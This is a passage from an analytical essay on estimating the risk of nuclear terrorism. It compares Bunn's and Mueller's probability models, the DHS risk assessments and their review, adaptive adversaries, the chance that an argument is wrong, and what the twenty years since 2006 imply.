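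The per-attempt probability is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.86 = 8.6 percent instead of 5.6, and the ten-year risk is 43 percent instead of 29. With just three stages, even a large difference between the groups raises the per-attempt probability by only about half.

The ten-year figure would fall further if the years were also dependent on one another. If the two groups are either both strong or both weak, with equal probability, and stay that way for the decade, the ten-year risk is 36 percent. A full version of Bunn's model would need probabilities for how many capable groups exist, how long they last and whether they share the same opportunities.

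Analysts can't use past attempts to measure how success at most stages affects the odds at the next, because no known attempt has got past acquisition. They could study how other complicated crimes succeed or fail at successive stages, though those crimes may depend on different skills. They could also ask experts for two estimates at each stage, one for a typical group and one for a group that has succeeded so far. If the two differ, the second is the correct one to use in the multiplication.

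## Can fixed probabilities describe terrorists who choose and adapt?

Even a correct conditional probability can go out of date when the people it describes react to events. A terrorist group picks its own route, can watch how governments respond, and may change its plan or give up. A valve, by contrast, doesn't choose when to fail, and replacing it doesn't make another valve more likely to fail. Downes and Hobbs therefore want analysts to pay more attention to how terrorists make decisions and adapt to security measures.

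### Choosing the best route

Bunn expects terrorists to choose the method they think most likely to work. But in his example, he assigns a share of attempts to each of four routes and keeps those shares the same even when he supposes that better security has changed the chances of success.

The opposite assumption is that every group knows the odds and always takes the best route. In Bunn's example that is insider theft, which succeeds 30 percent of the time. The per-attempt probability is then 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.084, and the ten-year probability is 41 percent instead of 29. The two assumptions also give different answers about what a defence achieves:

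| Change in security | Ten-year probability with fixed shares | Ten-year probability if groups take the best route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 percent | 41 percent |
| Insider theft half as likely to succeed | 23 percent | 29 percent |
| Insider theft impossible | 17 percent | 29 percent |
| Outsider theft impossible | 24 percent | 41 percent |
| Bunn's site security upgrades | 14 percent | 19 percent |

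Once insider theft becomes harder than the alternatives, groups switch to outsider theft or the black market, which both succeed 20 percent of the time, so making insider theft even harder does not reduce the risk further. Stopping outsider theft alone does not reduce the risk either, because no group was going to use that route. Bunn's upgrades cut the risk by about half under either assumption, because they make the three most promising routes harder at the same time. His main recommendation therefore holds, but his fixed shares could mislead a government deciding which single route to block.

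Real groups don't know the odds this well. Bunn notes that outsiders can learn little about a site's measures against disloyal staff until they have somebody inside. Insider theft is the best route in his example, but the two groups best known for seeking a bomb, al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, tried to buy material. Either they misjudged their chances or the probabilities in the example are wrong. Poor choices by terrorists can also make the risk lower than Bunn's figure. If every group relied on a state to supply the bomb or the material, the ten-year probability would be only 8 percent.

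### Giving up, or waiting for a better chance

Low odds of success may also reduce the number of attempts. Bunn expects that a group's willingness to try will depend on how likely it thinks it is to succeed. Mueller similarly says that even a chance of about one in ten would look very poor to people staking everything on it.

The effect could be large. If halving Bunn's per-attempt probability also halved the number of attempts, the ten-year figure would fall to 8 percent, rather than the 16 percent that would result from halving the probability alone. If every group required at least a 5 percent chance of success, lowering that chance from 5.6 to 4.9 percent would end all attempts. Nobody knows whether such a threshold exists, or whether it would be the same for a group that values the attempt for its own sake.

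Low odds deter a group only if it believes they are low. A group would never start if it believed Mueller's figure of one in 3.5 billion, so the risk would be even lower than his calculation implies. But some groups have started, which suggests they thought their chances were much better. Since none succeeded, they may well have been too optimistic.

Bunn also expects many groups to wait for a favourable opportunity before they act. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows why this matters for the estimate. Suppose the chance of success varies from month to month and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 percent. Attempts made in random months would succeed 5 percent of the time. A group that waits for a month with at least an 8 percent chance would succeed 9 percent of the time, although only one month in five would be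 that favourable. An expert who judges the plot by its average difficulty will therefore underestimate how often actual attempts succeed.

### The National Research Council's review

The US government faced this problem in its own assessments. In 2004 a presidential directive ordered regular assessments of biological threats, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed the first in 2006. According to a 2008 DHS briefing, a later directive extended the task to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, with updates at least every two years. This made the bioterrorism method a candidate for assessing nuclear terrorism too.

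DHS borrowed the method from reactor safety and later asked the National Research Council of the National Academies to review it. The council published its review as *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). DHS's event tree had 17 stages, from how often groups start attacks to whether the authorities detect one. Experts gave each outcome a probability conditional on some of the earlier ones. The analysts then multiplied each path's probability by the expected number of deaths and added up the results.

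A typical path had a probability of around one in 10 billion, which is smaller than Mueller's lower figure. But Mueller's figure is supposed to cover a whole type of plot, while each path was only one detailed version of an attack. The largest tree had 192,928 paths.

The National Research Council committee found that terrorists choose the outcome at 12 of the 17 stages, but DHS had treated every stage as a random event. The committee wrote that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". To supply it as an input, an expert would have to work out what the group could expect from each option through to the end of the plot, and the committee saw no evidence that the experts had done this. The probabilities also stayed the same when circumstances changed. If scientists discovered that one weapon was far more harmful than they had thought, the probability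 in the tree that terrorists would choose it would not change.

The committee also found errors in how DHS handled repeated attacks. If each further attack succeeds with probability λ, and the series ends at the first failure, the expected number of successful attacks after one success, including that first one, is

1 / (1 − λ)

With λ at 0.9 this is 10, but the original formula gave 1.25 and a corrected version gave 91. The committee thought the whole feature should be removed, because any detected attack, even a failed one, would change security so much that the old probabilities would no longer apply. Bunn's calculation has the same problem, because it assumes six attempts in a decade with equal odds. If the authorities discover the first plot, the odds for the second will probably be different.

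The committee advised DHS to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries who observe defences and pursue their own aims, and to try other models in addition to event trees. It also wanted fewer stages and simpler inputs. DHS had asked experts for a range of possible probabilities at each branch, and the committee showed that using only the average at each branch would give the same result. This holds if the uncertainties at different stages are unrelated, or if each average already takes account of success at the earlier stages. Otherwise, using only the averages causes the same error as multiplying one average pass rate twenty times.

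Until DHS corrected the faults, the committee said, nobody should base decisions on the assessment or extend it to chemical or radioactive threats.

DHS (2008) rejected this conclusion in a response to the draft. Its officials said the intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' aims and decisions before supplying the probabilities, so their numbers already reflected an intelligent adversary. One committee member had agreed at a meeting that this was possible. DHS also said that only one of the alleged mathematical errors was real, and that it had not affected the results. In public, DHS promised to adopt the recommendations it considered "credible, substantiated and actionable".

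### Can experts put a probability on a choice?

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the use of such probabilities. Two of them, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, had advised DHS on its reply, and Steven Bennett had managed the bioterrorism assessment. They use a common formula:

Risk = probability of attack × probability of success if attacked × consequences

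In their view, all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, whether they concern terrorists, storms or machines. An expert can take into account what he or she knows about a group's aims and abilities.

Louis Anthony Cox had criticised this formula in 2008. Brown and Cox summarise his criticism as being that the formula neglects dependence between its factors and doesn't show a government how to divide its spending. Dependence matters, for example, when thieves strike only while a site is badly guarded. Their chance of success is then higher than the average, as it was for the patient group. The formula is sound if "success if attacked" means success at the times thieves choose, but an expert may not know those times.

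Brown and Cox add that an estimate can become wrong because terrorists learn about it. For example, if experts rank five attacks by likelihood, a group that learns of the ranking might avoid the top two because it expects strong defences and the bottom two because they look too difficult. It would then choose the middle one, and the two attacks the experts thought most likely would not happen.

Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker may still learn things the defender doesn't know. In another of their examples, plan A has a 30 percent chance of success and plan B has a 60 percent chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. A government can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. If the attacker has to choose based on these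 odds, it will choose B, and the government should protect heavily against B.

Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. It chooses B 60 percent of the time and otherwise tries A. The expected deaths are:

Protecting against B only: 0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 180,000

Protecting against both: 0.6 × 200,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 200,000 = 144,000

Protecting against both is now better, although the government knows no more than before. Knowing more can also deter attackers. If they could test both plans first, 28 percent of the time they would find that neither works, and would not attack.

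Plenty of past data would not necessarily help either. Brown and Cox imagine these records of two types of attack:

| Attackers | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50 percent) | 10 of 11 (91 percent) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5 percent) | 100 of 1,000 (10 percent) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46 percent) | 110 of 1,011 (11 percent) |

Type B is easier for both kinds of attacker, but type A looks easier in the bottom row, only because the elite attackers nearly always chose it. A defender who sees only that row will conclude that type A is the bigger weakness. Strengthening defences against type A could push the elite attackers towards type B, where they succeed almost twice as often.

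These invented examples show what can go wrong, not how often it does. Ezell and colleagues are right that probability theory allows a probability for somebody else's choice, and the chain rule works for choices as well as for valves. But such a probability holds only for the defences the expert had in mind. It may be good enough to estimate today's risk, but an analyst comparing two policies needs a new estimate for each. The objection is therefore strongest when Bunn uses his model to compare policies, which he cares about more than estimating today's risk.

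### Models that work out the choice

The simplest alternative is a decision tree. It looks like an event tree, but wherever the attacker has a choice, the analyst works out which branch is best for the attacker instead of assigning probabilities. Chance events, such as whether a device works, keep their probabilities.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Terrorist Threats*, a 2002 paper by Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Seth Guikema, makes the probability of each attack proportional to how attractive it is to the terrorists. The analyst estimates this attractiveness from the attack's chance of success and how much the terrorists value the result. Better options are then more likely, but the model doesn't assume that the terrorists always find the best one.

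Suppose a group values success equally on two routes, which succeed 30 and 20 percent of the time. A government can lower these chances by a total of 20 percentage points, divided as it likes. The group sees the defences before it chooses. Its overall chance of success depends on the model:

| Defence | Route 1 | Route 2 | Half of attempts on each route | Proportional choice | Best route always |
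|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 percent | 20 percent | 25 percent | 26 percent | 30 percent |
| All on route 1 | 10 percent | 20 percent | 15 percent | 17 percent | 20 percent |
| All on route 2 | 30 percent | 0 | 15 percent | 30 percent | 30 percent |
| 15 points on route 1, 5 on route 2 | 15 percent | 15 percent | 15 percent | 15 percent | 15 percent |

When the model fixes half of the attempts on each route, all three defences look equally good. In the other two models, equalising the routes is the best defence and spending everything on route 2 is the worst.

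Game theory also covers the case in which the group cannot see the defences. Suppose the government must put all 20 points on one route. Its best policy is to choose the route at random, with a 75 percent chance of protecting route 1. Route 1 then succeeds 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 30 = 15 percent of the time, and route 2 succeeds 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 0 = 15 percent of the time, so the group gains nothing by preferring either. The group's own best policy is to pick each route half the time. That 50 percent was an assumption in the table, but here it is calculated, as the National Research Council committee wanted.

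The National Research Council committee offered DHS a decision tree, a game-theoretic model, and a three-stage model. In the three-stage model, the government invests, the attacker sees this and picks the most damaging attack, and the government responds with whatever it has. The committee did not know how long the game-theoretic model would take to run on a problem of realistic size. It also recommended red teaming, in which people play the terrorists, but warned that this reveals weaknesses without showing which defence is worth the money.

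DHS's best objection was that such models assume too clever an enemy. The government's own specialists could not always predict which choices would do the most damage, so terrorists were unlikely to know. Terrorists would choose based on the damage they expect, and DHS had even less data on that. The committee accepted that its three-stage model was very cautious, but thought that good managers should prepare for the worst. Preparing for the worst is a reasonable way to choose defences, but it makes the resulting probability an upper estimate. For nuclear terrorism, these models also still need an estimate of the chance that each route succeeds, and Mueller and Bunn disagree about that chance.

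### What official assessments do now

The most recent public account of official practice is the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), based on briefings that ended in 2023. DHS still uses probabilistic risk assessment, which models the probabilities and consequences of a set of scenarios, and uses simpler scoring methods when a request calls for them. It distinguishes between three types of attacker: international organisations, domestic groups, and small groups or lone actors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was extending its probabilistic methods to cover attackers' intentions and capabilities. Intelligence agencies mostly used structured discussion of the evidence instead.

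The DHS model includes the possibility that terrorists obtain a state's weapon, but not the state's own actions. It also leaves out insiders at nuclear facilities, because other agencies deal with them. This is a large omission for anyone who wants to estimate the probability of the whole plot. The National Academies' first report under the same title (2023) notes that insiders committed or helped with every theft of HEU or plutonium whose circumstances are known.

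The 2024 report recommends conditional probabilities that depend on earlier decisions by both sides, since reducing a weakness can change what an adversary does. Its committee did not check how well any agency follows this advice. It found few attempts to estimate the overall risk of nuclear terrorism. DHS had the means to make such an estimate, but other agencies either didn't know about its work or dismissed it.

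## How far can a very small estimate be trusted?

Analysts know that steps may depend on each other and that terrorists may adapt, so they can try to correct for those problems. But a calculation may also contain a fault that nobody has noticed. This possibility makes little difference to most estimates, but it can matter far more than the calculated figure when that figure is as small as one in 3.5 billion.

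### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, that is the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and that if it is unsound, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. This possibility alone adds one in a million to the total probability, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion.

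Now suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that Mueller's twenty-barrier argument is wrong, and that an attempt would then have one chance in 100 of succeeding. With his one in three at each barrier, the total is

0.999 × 1/3,486,784,401 + 0.001 × 0.01 = about 1/100,000

This total is 35,000 times Mueller's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the chance of overcoming each barrier is one in two, the total is 1 in 91,000. Mueller's two results differed by a factor of 3,300, but the corrected totals differ by only about a tenth, so it hardly matters which of his two probabilities is used for each barrier.

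The chance that Mueller's argument is flawed is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They suggest checking an argument's theory, model and calculations separately. Mueller's theory is the chain rule, which is a theorem, and his multiplication is correct. His model is open to doubt. It consists of the barriers he listed and the probabilities he gave them, for which he had no data. Calculations can also be wrong, as the error in Bunn's counterterrorism example shows.

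A flaw in an argument, however, does not always mean that the danger is greater than estimated. One safety analysis for an American particle collider put the chance that it would destroy the Earth below 2 in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of at least one mistake. Two researchers found a flaw after the collider had been running for five years. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but nobody would have been alive to observe its destruction. Their corrected estimate was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

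### Guesses about the second term

Both numbers in the second term are guesses, and the total depends heavily on them:

| Chance that Mueller's argument is wrong | Total if an attempt then has 1 chance in 10,000 | Total if it has 1 chance in 100 | Total if it has Bunn's 5.6 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,800 |
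| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 180 |

The formula gives a good reason to reject one in 3.5 billion, but it doesn't say what to put in its place.

Mueller's estimate of one in 3.5 billion is almost certainly not exactly right, but if the true figure were one in a billion, the error would hardly matter. The chance that Bunn's 5.6 percent is about right matters more. If that chance is above 1.8 percent, the total risk is above one in a thousand, and even Mueller's weaker claim fails. To defend that claim, he therefore needs to be at least 98 percent sure that Bunn is wrong. That is a lot of confidence about something that has never happened, though far less than an estimate of one in 3.5 billion requires.

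Ord and colleagues argue that doubt tends to raise an extremely low estimate, because almost any alternative is higher. If Mueller's argument had one chance in 1,000 of being wrong, and the true risk would then be zero, his figure would fall by only a tenth of a percent. Doubt can lower a larger estimate, such as Bunn's. If his model has an even chance of being wrong, and an attempt would then succeed one time in 100, his 5.6 percent falls to 3.3 percent.

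A more serious objection is that the same formula can inflate any remote danger, since nobody can prove even that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel. This answer doesn't work for nuclear terrorism, where the mechanism is clear and better security plainly makes an attack less likely. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on public risk assessment, discusses a related worry, that a large enough imagined disaster could justify prohibiting almost anything. It sets the worry aside for AI because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Bunn could defend his estimate the same way, but this defense isn't open to somebody who starts from Mueller's estimate and adds a guessed chance of error.

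The correction also may not change whether spending on nuclear security is justified. With Bunn's rate of attempts and his estimate of $4 trillion in damage, a one in 100,000 chance of success per attempt gives an expected loss of about $24 million a year. Mueller's original odds give about $700. Neither loss would justify the billions of dollars governments have spent.

### When tiny estimates are reliable

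Some very small probabilities are trustworthy. Lottery organisers can rely on odds below one in a million because they designed the draw and can test it. When no such test is possible, several independent arguments can help. If two arguments each have a one in 100 chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is one in 10,000.

Ord and colleagues give the example of a 2008 study of whether the Large Hadron Collider could make a dangerous black hole. Its first argument was that any such black hole should evaporate immediately. Its second was that, if the black hole did not evaporate, there were physical reasons to think that collisions in nature would already have revealed the danger. Most of the study dealt with the case in which both arguments failed, and concluded that the survival of very dense stars still ruled out a black hole that could consume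 the Earth quickly.

Even so, the combined argument could be wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the study, spoke of a probability below 10^−40. The paper objects that the chance of an error in such an estimate is far greater than the estimate itself.

Mueller supports his total with one argument, and all twenty of its numbers come from the same guess. A second argument would strengthen his case only if it did not rely on that guess.

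### Ranges instead of single guesses

Most people who multiply uncertain factors use a single best guess for each. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) show in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* how misleading this can be. The paradox is that intelligent life ought to be common in a galaxy with so many stars, yet nobody has seen any sign of it. People usually estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as how often life begins on a suitable planet.

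"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" begins with a simplified example. Nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life around a star, and each is known only to lie between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, which makes the product one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10^−44. When a computer instead repeatedly drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21 percent of the time.

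The average was still 100 civilisations, because the factors varied independently. But a few draws with very large numbers raised the average, while many others produced almost no civilisations.

For the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues chose ranges that reflect current science. The widest was for how readily life begins, where they allowed for an uncertainty of 200 orders of magnitude. The average was 27 million civilisations, but the median was 0.32, and there was a 52 percent chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy. (Analysts have since used ranges in the same way for the risk from AI.)

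Using a range for each barrier doesn't by itself change Mueller's estimate. If the chance of passing each barrier could be anything from 0 to 67 percent, independently of the others, the average product is still one in 3.5 billion. The median falls to about one in 1.2 trillion, but the chance that a single attempt succeeds is the average. Only an unknown that the barriers share, like the single pass rate considered earlier, would raise that chance.

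Mueller's product is right if one in three is his average estimate for each barrier, but it may be too low if one in three is only a typical value. Suppose the true chance at each barrier is equally likely to be half his guess or double it, which is one in six or two in three. The average is then 42 percent, and the product is one in 40 million, 87 times his figure.

Sandberg and colleagues also split published estimates into their factors and recombined them at random, which gave a 30 percent chance that humanity is alone. The same method can be applied to the three parts of a plot where Mueller's barriers correspond to Bunn's figures: obtaining material through insiders, building the bomb and delivering it. Two sources are too few for more than an illustration. Choosing either Mueller's or Bunn's number for each part gives eight combinations. The resulting probabilities range from 8.4 percent,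 using only Bunn's numbers, to 1 in 390 million, using only Mueller's with a one-in-three chance of overcoming each barrier. Four are above 1 in 32,000 and four are below 1 in 147,000, but the average of all eight is about 1 in 93.

The risk looks remote at the middle of this range but serious at the average. The average is the right figure for expected losses, but 98 percent of it comes from the single combination in which Bunn is right about everything. The average therefore depends heavily on how likely that combination is, and recombining the numbers at random means assuming it has one chance in eight.

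### Is nuclear terrorism a "virtual risk"?

Downes and Hobbs also discuss the Drake equation, but as an example of a calculation that can't give a meaningful answer. They explain that an analyst judges an event that has never happened by comparing it with similar events whose frequency is known. They call the distance between those events and the one in question the knowledge gap. Training can make experts better at expressing their beliefs as probabilities, but it can't make up for the lack of cases.

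When the gap is too wide, they call the risk "virtual", a term from the risk researcher John Adams. Their standard example is an invasion by hostile aliens. They put nuclear terrorism in the same category and consider any attempt to quantify such a risk "ungrounded numerical speculation".

They would keep the models but have a group of experts work through one together, record where its members disagree and investigate why. Researchers could also use an event tree to divide a plot into decisions and study these by separate methods. Research on other illegal markets, for instance, might help them study the black-market route.

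In a blog post, *How Likely Is Nuclear Terrorism?*, Kocher reaches a similar conclusion about the experts who put the chance of an attack as high as 50 percent in ten years. He gives such claims essentially no credibility because there are no cases to extrapolate from. Gary Ackerman, who had studied the subject for over a decade, replied in the comments that he had questioned a varied group of experts over several months and got results much like those of earlier surveys. Kocher answered that we learn little from agreement among experts if none of them has a way to predict accurately. This fair point applies equally to the match between Bunn's result and Lugar's survey. But Kocher also makes a rough estimate of his own when he writes that his gut reaction is that the odds are really low.

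The comparison with aliens goes too far, because, as the National Academies note, there is a great deal of data on terrorism in general and some on past attempts to get nuclear weapons. Downes and Hobbs accept that relevant information exists, but consider it too sparse and too open to interpretation. They don't say how wide a knowledge gap has to be before a probability becomes meaningless, so it is hard to tell why they think the gap is too wide for nuclear terrorism.

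Governments also have to decide how much to spend on prevention, even if no one can calculate the risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that risk management in general has to use probabilities that are often imprecise, disputed and drawn from experts' qualitative judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice.

Bunn could accept most of what Downes and Hobbs recommend, since he never claimed his model makes the answer reliable and offers it partly to show where people disagree. They differ mainly over whether to print a total. Downes and Hobbs have a point against printing one, because Bunn's abstract gives both the 29 percent and the $1.17 trillion, where readers can easily see them without reading his warnings. The National Academies also found the policy relevance of an overall risk analysis "unclear", though they thought risk analysis could help with narrower questions, such as which nuclear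 facilities to inspect and how often.

The evidence is too weak to distinguish 29 percent from 15 percent, or one in 3.5 billion from one in a million, but many decisions don't need that much precision. If an attack would cost $4 trillion, a programme that costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk is worth the money when the yearly risk is above 1 in 2,000. An official who gives Bunn's model a 1.5 percent chance of being about right, and otherwise accepts Mueller's estimate, would put the risk just above that threshold. Whether Bunn's model deserves even a 1.5 percent chance is also a matter of judgement, but experts can debate that without first agreeing on a number for every step.

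## What can the record since 2006 tell us about the estimates?

Bunn published his model in September 2006, and no terrorist group has set off a nuclear bomb in the twenty years since. Mueller would have expected this and Garwin would not, so it is evidence about who was closer to the truth. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely twenty years without an attack were under each forecast.

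### Twenty years without an attack

At Bunn's estimated risk of 3.4 percent a year, the chance of twenty years without an attack is 0.966^20, or 50 percent. The last column of the table below compares each forecast with Mueller's, again using Bunn's rate of attempts for Mueller.

| Forecast | Risk per year | Chance of twenty quiet years | How many times likelier on Mueller's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
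| Mueller, at one in three per barrier | 1 in 5.8 billion | practically 100 percent | 1 |
| Lewis | 2 percent | 67 percent | 1.5 |
| Bunn | 3.4 percent | 50 percent | 2 |
| Allison, at 51 percent per decade | 6.9 percent | 24 percent | 4 |
| Garwin's lower figure | 10 percent | 12 percent | 8 |
| Garwin's main figure | 20 percent | 1.2 percent | 87 |

The record since 2006 is twice as likely under Mueller's estimate as under Bunn's, so by Bayes' rule the odds in favour of Mueller's estimate should double. Someone who thought in 2006 that the two were equally likely to be right should now favour Mueller's by two to one, which leaves Bunn's a one in three chance. Someone who gave Bunn's estimate a 10 percent chance of being right should now give it about 5 percent.

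Twenty years without an attack is weak evidence against Bunn's model. If there are still no attacks, the odds against it will reach ten to one only in about 2073. But even the factor of two so far can matter to a decision. The official who gave the model a 1.5 percent chance of being about right could just justify a programme costing $1 billion a year. If the official made that judgement in 2006, the chance should now be about 0.8 percent, and the programme is no longer worth its cost.

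Garwin's estimate of 20 percent a year fits the record much worse. It covered only American and European cities, so he presumably thought the worldwide risk was even higher. In the testimony that Arms Control Wonk reprinted, he added that the figure "could be 10 percent", which fits rather better. Lewis had called the 20 percent "a bit much", and twenty years without a nuclear terrorist attack were 58 times as likely under his own guess as under Garwin's 20 percent.

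Statisticians often reject a hypothesis if what happened would have had less than a 5 percent chance under it. By that standard, the years without a nuclear terrorist attack since 2006 rule out only a constant risk above about 14 percent a year.

The calculation also assumes that the risk was the same every year and that the years were independent. If the risk was instead equally likely to be 6.8 percent every year or zero every year, as in the earlier example of dependence between years, the chance of twenty years without an attack is 62 percent. Those twenty years would also lower the probability that the risk is 6.8 percent from 50 to 20 percent, and the expected risk for next year to 1.3 percent. So somebody who accepted Bunn's figure in 2006 may have good reason to use a lower one now.

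### Allison's forecast and his reply

Allison wrote in 2004 that terrorists would more likely than not explode a nuclear bomb somewhere in the world within a decade. He bet colleagues $51 against their $49 that it would happen before the end of 2014, and lost. In *Nuclear Terrorism: Did We Beat the Odds or Change Them?* (2018), he stood by the forecast and put the odds of an attack before the end of 2024 at 51 percent or higher. That period also passed without an attack.

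Allison's first defence is statistical. If a coin is said to have a 51 percent chance of landing heads, one toss that lands tails is very little evidence against that figure. Allison says it would take a lifetime without an attack to refute his estimate. By the 5 percent standard it would take a little over forty years, so he exaggerates somewhat, but he is right that one decade is not enough.

The coin comparison is slightly misleading, though, because nobody had measured the 51 percent beforehand. We don't know whether this is Allison's coin or one that practically always lands tails, and two tails in a row are about four times as likely with the second coin.

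The renewed forecast also implied a higher annual risk than the original. Allison was assessing the risk as of the end of 2017, when three years of the new decade had already passed without an attack. A 51 percent chance over the remaining seven years works out to 9.7 percent a year, compared with 6.9 percent for the original ten.

His second defence is that governments changed the odds. In his 2009 article, Allison had said the forecast applied if governments stayed "on autopilot", doing no more and no less than they were already doing. They did much more, killing or capturing most of al-Qaeda's leaders, removing all weapons-usable material from more than a dozen countries, and closing or converting over fifty civilian research reactors that had used HEU. So a decade without a nuclear terrorist attack can't refute the forecast as he had worded it, although his bets, as he describes them,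 had no such condition.

Policy could in principle make a very large difference. Allison cites a calculation he credits to the investor Warren Buffett, in which cutting the yearly risk from 10 percent to 1 percent raises the chance of fifty years without an attack from 0.5 percent to 60.5 percent. For policy to reconcile Garwin's estimate with the record, governments would have had to cut the yearly risk to about a sixth of his figure from the start. Even then, the chance of twenty years without an attack would have been only about 50 percent.

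Allison credits prevention with averting "the future we feared", but he also thinks new dangers have offset the gains, among them North Korea's growing arsenal and the end of most nuclear security cooperation between the United States and Russia. If the gains and losses had balanced throughout, prevention could not explain why the first decade passed without an attack. He could answer that the gains came first, since much of the cooperation ended only in 2014. The absence of attacks can't show whether governments reduced a large risk or the risk was small all along, because either could have produced the same record.

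### What should have happened on the way to an attack

An explosion is the last event in a plot, and Bunn's example also implies how many plots should have reached the earlier stages. At 0.6 attempts a year, twenty years should have brought twelve attempts:

| Stage | Expected number in twenty years | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition attempts | 12 | practically zero |
| A group obtains a weapon or enough material | 2.4 | 7 percent |
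| A group has a working bomb | 0.96 | 37 percent |
| A bomb explodes | 0.67 | 50 percent |

The earlier stages offer a stricter test because the estimates imply more events there. But an attempt or a theft, unlike an explosion, may stay secret.

The known attempts, by al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, mostly date from before the model. *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, Malin and colleagues, 2016) reports that al-Qaeda was still seeking a bomb in 2002 and 2003, when it tried to buy three objects that it believed were Russian nuclear weapons. The group later lost many of its leaders, including Osama bin Laden.

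According to Bunn and colleagues, Islamic State had more money, territory and ability to recruit experts than al-Qaeda had at its strongest, but there was no public evidence that it had a significant nuclear weapons programme. The most worrying sign was that some of its operatives had recorded many hours of video of the home of a senior official at a Belgian nuclear research centre. Investigators could not establish why. The group also reportedly spent more than a year trying to buy "red mercury", a mythical substance that swindlers sell as bomb material.

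Suppose the red mercury episode counts as an attempt and is the only one since 2006 to become public. Bunn's original figures implied that between a third and two thirds of attempts came to light. At that rate, we should know of four to eight of the twelve expected attempts by now, and the chance of knowing of at most one is between 0.3 and 9 percent. Bunn's rate of attempts therefore looks too high, unless plotters became better at hiding or governments disclosed less of what they found. Governments may well have disclosed less, and details of al-Qaeda's programme took years to emerge.

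If there were two attempts in twenty years, one of them still secret, the rate of attempts would be 0.1 a year and Bunn's ten-year risk would fall from 29 percent to 5.6 percent. But then the lack of an explosion would be almost no evidence of how hard a plot is. Bunn's odds of success would give an 89 percent chance of no explosion, so the record would favor Mueller's odds over Bunn's by only about 1.1 to one, instead of two to one.

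The National Academies know of no case in which terrorists had a nuclear weapon or an improvised device. Bunn's example gave a 7 percent chance that no group would obtain enough material, whereas Mueller's odds for obtaining it through insiders gave a 95 percent chance. If no group did obtain enough, that outcome was 14 times as likely under Mueller's odds as under Bunn's. This ratio replaces the earlier two to one and should not be multiplied by it, since a group without material can't cause an explosion. The ratio also depends on how many acquisitions could have gone unnoticed. If half of the groups that obtained material but never set off a bomb would have escaped notice, Bunn's example gives a 19 percent chance of no known acquisition, rather than 7.

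Bunn could accept this result and keep his 20 percent chance of acquisition by assuming fewer than twelve attempts. If two groups each made one attempt with a 20 percent chance of success, both would fail 64 percent of the time. The record is evidence against many attempts and good odds together, but we can't tell from it which assumption is wrong.

### Seizures of material

The best data concern material that police and border guards have recovered. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, keeps a database of incidents that states report voluntarily. According to NEI Magazine, it contained 4,626 incidents from 1993 to the end of 2025, including 359 that were or probably were connected with trafficking or malicious use. Incidents involving nuclear material are declining. The agency describes confirmed trafficking as rare and mostly opportunistic, typically involving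 small quantities and people hoping to make money. The annual total rose from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025, mainly because states reported older incidents late.

Very few of these cases involve anything usable in a bomb. The IAEA initially counted 18 confirmed cases of trafficking in HEU or plutonium from 1993 to 2004, a few of them in kilogram quantities. Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* gives 12 cases with enriched uranium and two with plutonium since 1993. The later number is smaller, presumably because the agency had changed its categories, so the two figures are not evidence of a trend.

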